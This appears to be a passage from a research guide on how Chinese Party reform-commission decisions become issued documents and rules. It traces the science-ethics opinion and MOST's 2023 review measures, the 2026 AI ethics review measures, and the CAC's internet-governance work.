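It is safest to search for the main Chinese words of the title given in the official report of the meeting. The regulations require the issuer's name at the front of the title, so even an unchanged document gets a slightly longer title when it is issued. For example, the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (2022) reported that the Commission had passed 《关于加强数字政府建设的指导意见》, and the State Council issued the guidance under the same title with its own name in front.

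Plans are harder to find. The regulations list fifteen types of official document, including opinions, decisions and notices, but not plans. Organs often send out a plan as an attachment to a notice (通知), so a search limited to documents of the "plan" type may miss it. The General Office of the State Council sent out the 2022 guide to government data this way.

English titles are even less reliable. Xinhua's English report calls the tutoring document "guidelines" on "tutoring", while WilmerHale calls it "Opinions" on "training". Grünberg and Brussee use two English names for the national parks plan in the same chapter. Nicknames such as "double reduction" or 数据二十条 (the "20 data articles") are useful for finding commentary but don't appear in the formal titles.

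A likely match may not mention the Commission. The digital-government guidance, for example, refers to decisions of the Central Committee and the State Council but never to the Commission. Interviews released with a document, or later documents that cite it, can show that the Commission approved it. In 潘 (2022), a Xinhua interview about the data opinion, an NDRC official explains that the agency led the drafting and that the Commission's 26th meeting passed the result. The guide to government data mentions the Commission's 17th meeting next to an opinion on data sharing, 国办发〔2021〕6号, which is very probably what that meeting passed. Such a citation gives the issuer, year and number even if the text is not online.

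### Documents with no public text

The lack of a published text is poor evidence that the leadership has dropped a policy. The data opinion was still unpublished in November 2022, five months after approval, and came out a few weeks later. The long-term care opinion stayed unpublished for more than a year. Other documents go only to officials.

The guidance on integrating artificial intelligence with the real economy, which the Commission passed on 19 March 2019, is harder to trace. Asia Times reported the broad aims from the meeting, including turning more research into practical uses and encouraging companies to innovate. No issued text appears to have become public in the seven and a half years since, and there is no public record of who issued it, if anyone did.

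Two later documents are easy to mistake for the 2019 guidance. In 2022 MOST and other ministries issued guiding opinions on finding new settings in which to use AI. Their "main theme", as translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the "deep integration of AI with the real economy". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, from 2025, promotes the use of AI across almost every industry. Both have different titles from the 2019 guidance and came years after the meeting, so neither can simply be that guidance published late, though their drafters may well have drawn on it.

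The policy clearly survived, whatever happened to the document. The guidance seems most likely to have been circulated internally, because the Commission had finished with the text and the subject remained a priority. Newer ministry plans may instead have superseded it before anyone signed it. A later official document that cited the guidance by number would show that it had been issued and by which authority.

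## How MOST and the CAC turn an issued document into rules

The Commission passed eleven documents on 24 July 2019, including a plan to set up a national science and technology ethics committee and an opinion on a comprehensive system of internet governance. MOST took up ethics and the CAC took up internet governance. The later ethics documents cite the earlier ones, so a reader can trace the work from 2019 to rules for AI developers in 2026. There are many rules on internet governance, but almost nothing in them connects them to the opinion.

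### Science and technology ethics, 2019 to 2023

The official report of the 2019 meeting, as carried by 郑州晚报 (2019), explains in one sentence that the new committee would strengthen coordination to help build a complete and consistent system of ethics governance. MOST then drafted an opinion on what the system should consist of. According to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, it put the draft online for public comment in July 2021, nearly five months before the Commission passed it.

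| Date | Step | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2019 | The Commission passes the plan for the ethics committee | |
| 28 July 2021 | MOST publishes a draft of the ethics opinion | 735 |
| 17 December 2021 | The Commission passes the opinion | 142 |
| 20 March 2022 | Xinhua announces that the two General Offices have issued it | 93 |
| 4 April 2023 | Draft review measures come out for comment | 380 |
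| 7 September 2023 | MOST and nine other bodies issue the measures | 156 |
| 8 October 2023 | MOST publishes them | 31 |
| 1 December 2023 | The measures take effect | 54 |

The 93-day gap between the meeting and the announcement is ordinary, but the ministry's part took much longer. AGORA's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (Draft for Feedback)* dates the draft measures to April 2023, more than a year after the opinion. The review procedure did not apply to laboratories until almost two years after the Commission's approval.

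MOST's draft and Xinhua's report of the December 2021 meeting both call the document a "guiding opinion" (指导意见), but the two General Offices issued it as an "opinion", so at least the title changed after the meeting passed the text. CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025) describes the change as a downgrade in authority. I doubt that, because the regulations on official documents list opinions as a type and don't mention guiding opinions, and the two General Offices far outrank the MOST department that wrote the draft.

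The contents changed less, though the issued text adds a requirement to follow laws and regulations and a commitment to the Party's centralised leadership of science. Its five principles, including respect for life and reasonable control of risk, are the ones Xi listed at the December meeting.

Article 1 of the 2023 measures cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and the opinion, by its full title 《关于加强科技伦理治理的意见》, as their basis (依据). Neither the article nor the covering notice mentions the Commission, so a reader can trace the measures to the Commission only through the opinion.

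MOST issued the measures under a notice with an ordinary document number, 国科发监〔2023〕167号, rather than by ministerial order. They are therefore almost certainly not a formal ministry rule, and can't create penalties. Article 47 lists violations, such as forging an ethics approval, but leaves punishment to whichever authority has power under existing laws and regulations.

### Which AI research needs a second review

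The opinion directs ministries and local authorities to have experts re-examine the results of ethics reviews for high-risk research, and directs the national ethics committee to draw up a list of what counts as high-risk. A company reading the opinion in 2022 could not tell whether its own project would need this second review.

The measures answer that question with an annex of seven types of research. Four concern biology and brain implants. The other three cover most of what an AI developer would need to check:

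- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for settings with risks to safety or health

Suppose a company wants to develop a system of the second type. Its ethics committee, which must have at least seven members and include outsiders, reviews the project first. If two thirds of the members present approve, the company applies to the provincial authority or the relevant ministry for re-examination. That authority convenes at least five experts, none of them from the company's committee, to judge whether the first review followed the rules and reached a reasonable conclusion. Two thirds of the experts must agree. Each stage should normally take no more than 30 days.

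The project then goes back to the company's committee, which must decide "according to" (根据) the experts' opinion. This probably makes an objection binding, though the measures don't specify what happens if the committee approves the project anyway. The company has 30 days to register an approved project on a national platform, and the committee must normally check on it at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for ordinary projects.

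Zhou Weijia, Sun Yue and Zhou Jiyin (2024), in a commentary in *Chinese Medical Ethics*, credit the measures with pioneering expert re-examination. The opinion already contained the idea, and the measures added the procedure and the list. The law firm Han Kun (2023) describes the change more usefully for companies in *企业或需自设伦理委员会*, writing that the earlier ethics documents were broad guidance and lacked provisions that anyone could readily apply.

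### What the 2023 reorganisation changed

The opinion put the national ethics committee in charge of the high-risk list, but the measures have MOST publish it. The Party and the government reorganised both bodies in the period between the two documents.

The legislature approved the State Council's part of the reorganisation on 10 March 2023, and the authorities released the full Party and state plan on 16 March, according to NPC Observer (2023). MOST lost several planning responsibilities. People's Daily reported that high-tech industry and science parks went to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and rural science to the agriculture ministry. MOST kept research integrity, the supervision and evaluation of science, and policy for the system as a whole. The summary in CSET's *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* describes the ministry as "weakened", which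 is fair with respect to its portfolio. But the plan also created a Central Science and Technology Commission within the Party and made MOST its working office, which gave the ministry a direct channel to the Party leadership.

The ethics committee that the Reform Commission approved in 2019 to coordinate the whole system had become mainly an adviser by 2023. It survived as an expert body under the new commission, according to PolicyCN, but two notices from that year suggest that it lost its role in approving measures. In February, the National Health Commission and three other bodies issued ethics measures for medical research on people, and stated that the ethics committee had passed them and the State Council had consented. In September, the notice for MOST's broader measures cited the consent of the Central Science and Technology Commission and didn't mention the ethics committee. Under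 Article 40, MOST should seek the committee's professional and academic advice on important matters.

### The AI ethics measures of 2026

MIIT led the next step, which fits its larger role after 2023. On 7 August 2025, it opened a consultation on ethics measures specifically for AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The CAC co-wrote the draft, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final title replaced "management" with "review", so a search for the draft's exact title will miss the final measures.

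MIIT and nine other departments issued the final version on 20 March 2026, 225 days after the consultation opened and four years to the day after Xinhua published the ethics opinion. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' physics institute (中科院物理所) reprinted the text in a bulletin. Article 1 cites both the opinion and the 2023 measures. The document took effect on issue, but Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reported it only on 3 April, so it seems to have been formally in force for two weeks before most developers could have known about it. The measures set out procedures and deadlines, although Xinhua calls them a "guideline".

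The three types of AI work that need re-examination are the same as in 2023, and an official question-and-answer text in 中国电子报 describes them in the same words as the old annex. Responsibilities have changed, however. MIIT and MOST now draw up the AI list together. Centrally owned companies, and universities and institutes directly under central bodies, apply to the relevant ministry for re-examination, while everyone else applies locally. A developer without a capable committee can pay or commission an outside "service center" to do the first review, but the same center can't also re-examine the project.

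Article 26 may matter more than any of these. It exempts a project from re-examination if other rules already require registration, filing or approval and include ethics among the conditions. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms require filing for services that can shape public opinion, a category that overlaps heavily with the second type on the list. Those rules also require providers to have a system for ethics review. Many of the systems most likely to worry the authorities could therefore go through the CAC's filing process without reaching an expert panel. How many do so depends on whether the CAC treats ethics as a real condition of filing.

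Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes a full English translation of the rules. No article in the translation requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although the introduction says they must. Under the translated rules, reviewers are to consider whether developers have taken steps against "algorithmic exploitation" and whether users can intervene in a system, but the introduction describes a mandatory human override in the algorithms that manage drivers and couriers.

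The measures remain a trial, though AI developers are subject to them as of late 2026. In May 2026 MIIT, the ministry in charge, started a pilot programme in provinces that host national AI pilot zones to find practical ways of carrying them out, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). That appears to be the latest national step.

### The internet-governance opinion and the CAC

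The internet opinion, 《关于加快建立网络综合治理体系的意见》, is much harder to trace. China Daily's bilingual report on the 2019 meeting has one sentence about it, which mentions improving the country's capacity to govern the internet. In a set of slides, Cheng Le of Zhejiang University quotes a fuller version that describes a system covering leadership, positive publicity, content control, cooperation with society, law and technology.

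No issued text seems to be public, and neither the issuer nor the date of issue is clear. A similarly titled opinion on online civility, 《关于加强网络文明建设的意见》, is a different document. The two General Offices issued that opinion in September 2021, and Xinhua summarised it in some detail.

The CAC issued provisions on online content in December 2019, and its provisions on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Both open by naming the laws and State Council regulations they are based on, and neither names the opinion. Han Kun's 2026 overview of Chinese AI regulation likewise places the algorithm provisions, and the later ones on AI-generated content, under the national laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

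The missing citation is weak evidence that the opinion had no influence. The CAC's provisions are formal rules, which must be based on laws or on the State Council's regulations, decisions and orders. A Party opinion wouldn't qualify, even if the drafters had followed it closely. MOST's measures could cite the ethics opinion because they were a less formal kind of document.

Observers infer these links from timing and wording, and both are weak evidence. The content provisions appeared five months after the meeting and cover part of the same subject, but the CAC had published a draft in September 2019, seven weeks after the meeting, so its staff had probably started work before the meeting. Cheng traces the plan for a "comprehensive system of internet governance" to the 2017 Party congress, so an official who uses the phrase may be referring to the congress rather than the opinion. It is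 reasonable to describe the provisions and the opinion as part of the same policy, but saying that the provisions implement the opinion would require a statement from the CAC, and the provisions contain none.

### Who assigns the work and who checks it

The division plan that the Commission passed in August 2024 assigns responsibility for the reforms of that July's plenum. According to Xinhua's report of the meeting, both lead units (牵头单位) and participating units (参与单位) must research the major reforms, write plans for carrying them out, report back and ask for instructions. The division plan doesn't seem to be public, so outsiders usually learn which ministry leads on a measure only when that ministry publishes something.

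Documents from lower-level bodies can show more clearly who is responsible for each task. In October 2022, almost seven months after the ethics opinion came out and well before MOST's measures, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Party group issued its own document for carrying out the opinion. The document assigns its first task, improving the academy's ethics system, to the academy's supervision and audit bureau and all its institutes, which are listed in brackets after the task's heading. Organisations under a ministry or academy may therefore have to act on an opinion before any national measures exist.

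The August 2024 report mentions reform inspections (督察), evaluations of results, and the Party's wider inspections of its own organisations (巡视巡察), but doesn't specify who carries out each. The Reform Office presumably runs many of the reform inspections, but its findings rarely reach the public.

The 2023 reorganisation is a better-documented case of the Commission overseeing work after a decision. The plan, as printed in 郑州晚报 (2023), made the Commission responsible for coordinating the changes under the Politburo Standing Committee. Central bodies were to finish by the end of 2023 and local ones by the end of 2024. Provincial Party committees led the local changes, filed their plans with the Central Committee and had to report major problems.

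Provinces have their own reform commissions. The city's Party secretary, Yin Li, chaired the 19th meeting of Beijing's commission on 17 July 2026, with the mayor, Yin Yong, as deputy, according to Beijing Daily's *北京市委全面深化改革委员会召开第十九次会议* (2026). The commission reviewed four local documents, on neighbourhood planning, areas linked to the free trade zone, remote supervision of businesses, and the city's old brands. The report uses only the word "reviewed" (审议), so it doesn't establish that all four passed.

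The free trade plan looks like a local response to the opinion that the central Commission passed in August 2024, nearly two years earlier. The subject fits, but the report doesn't cite that opinion. The city office for the free trade zone and the opening of services is to lead the work, other departments are to support it, and the districts concerned are to carry out the construction tasks. The report records the work that Beijing assigned but doesn't cover inspections or the results of earlier tasks.

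### Evidence that a task was done

If the task was to write a document, the issued text shows that it was done. The ethics opinion called for rules on review, and the 2023 measures are those rules. Setting up an institution takes more proof, because an announcement can create a committee that never does anything. The February 2023 notice on medical research records the national ethics committee passing a specific set of measures, which is better evidence that the committee was working than the approval of the plan to create it.

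It is much harder to tell whether laboratories and companies have changed what they do. Most of the information the ethics system collects comes from the organisations it supervises. Each one registers its committee on the national platform and, by 31 March every year, submits a report on the committee's work and any listed projects. Under the opinion's closing paragraph, ministries and local authorities report in turn to the national ethics committee. These reports could show that a committee exists and that someone has filled in the forms. A project stopped by a committee, or a penalty for skipping re-examination, would be stronger evidence that the reviews affect what organisations do.

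The 2023 measures call for openness about review systems and procedures, but neither they nor the 2026 measures require anyone to publish individual decisions. An outsider can't tell from the published rules how many AI projects have gone to an expert panel, or whether a panel has ever turned one down.
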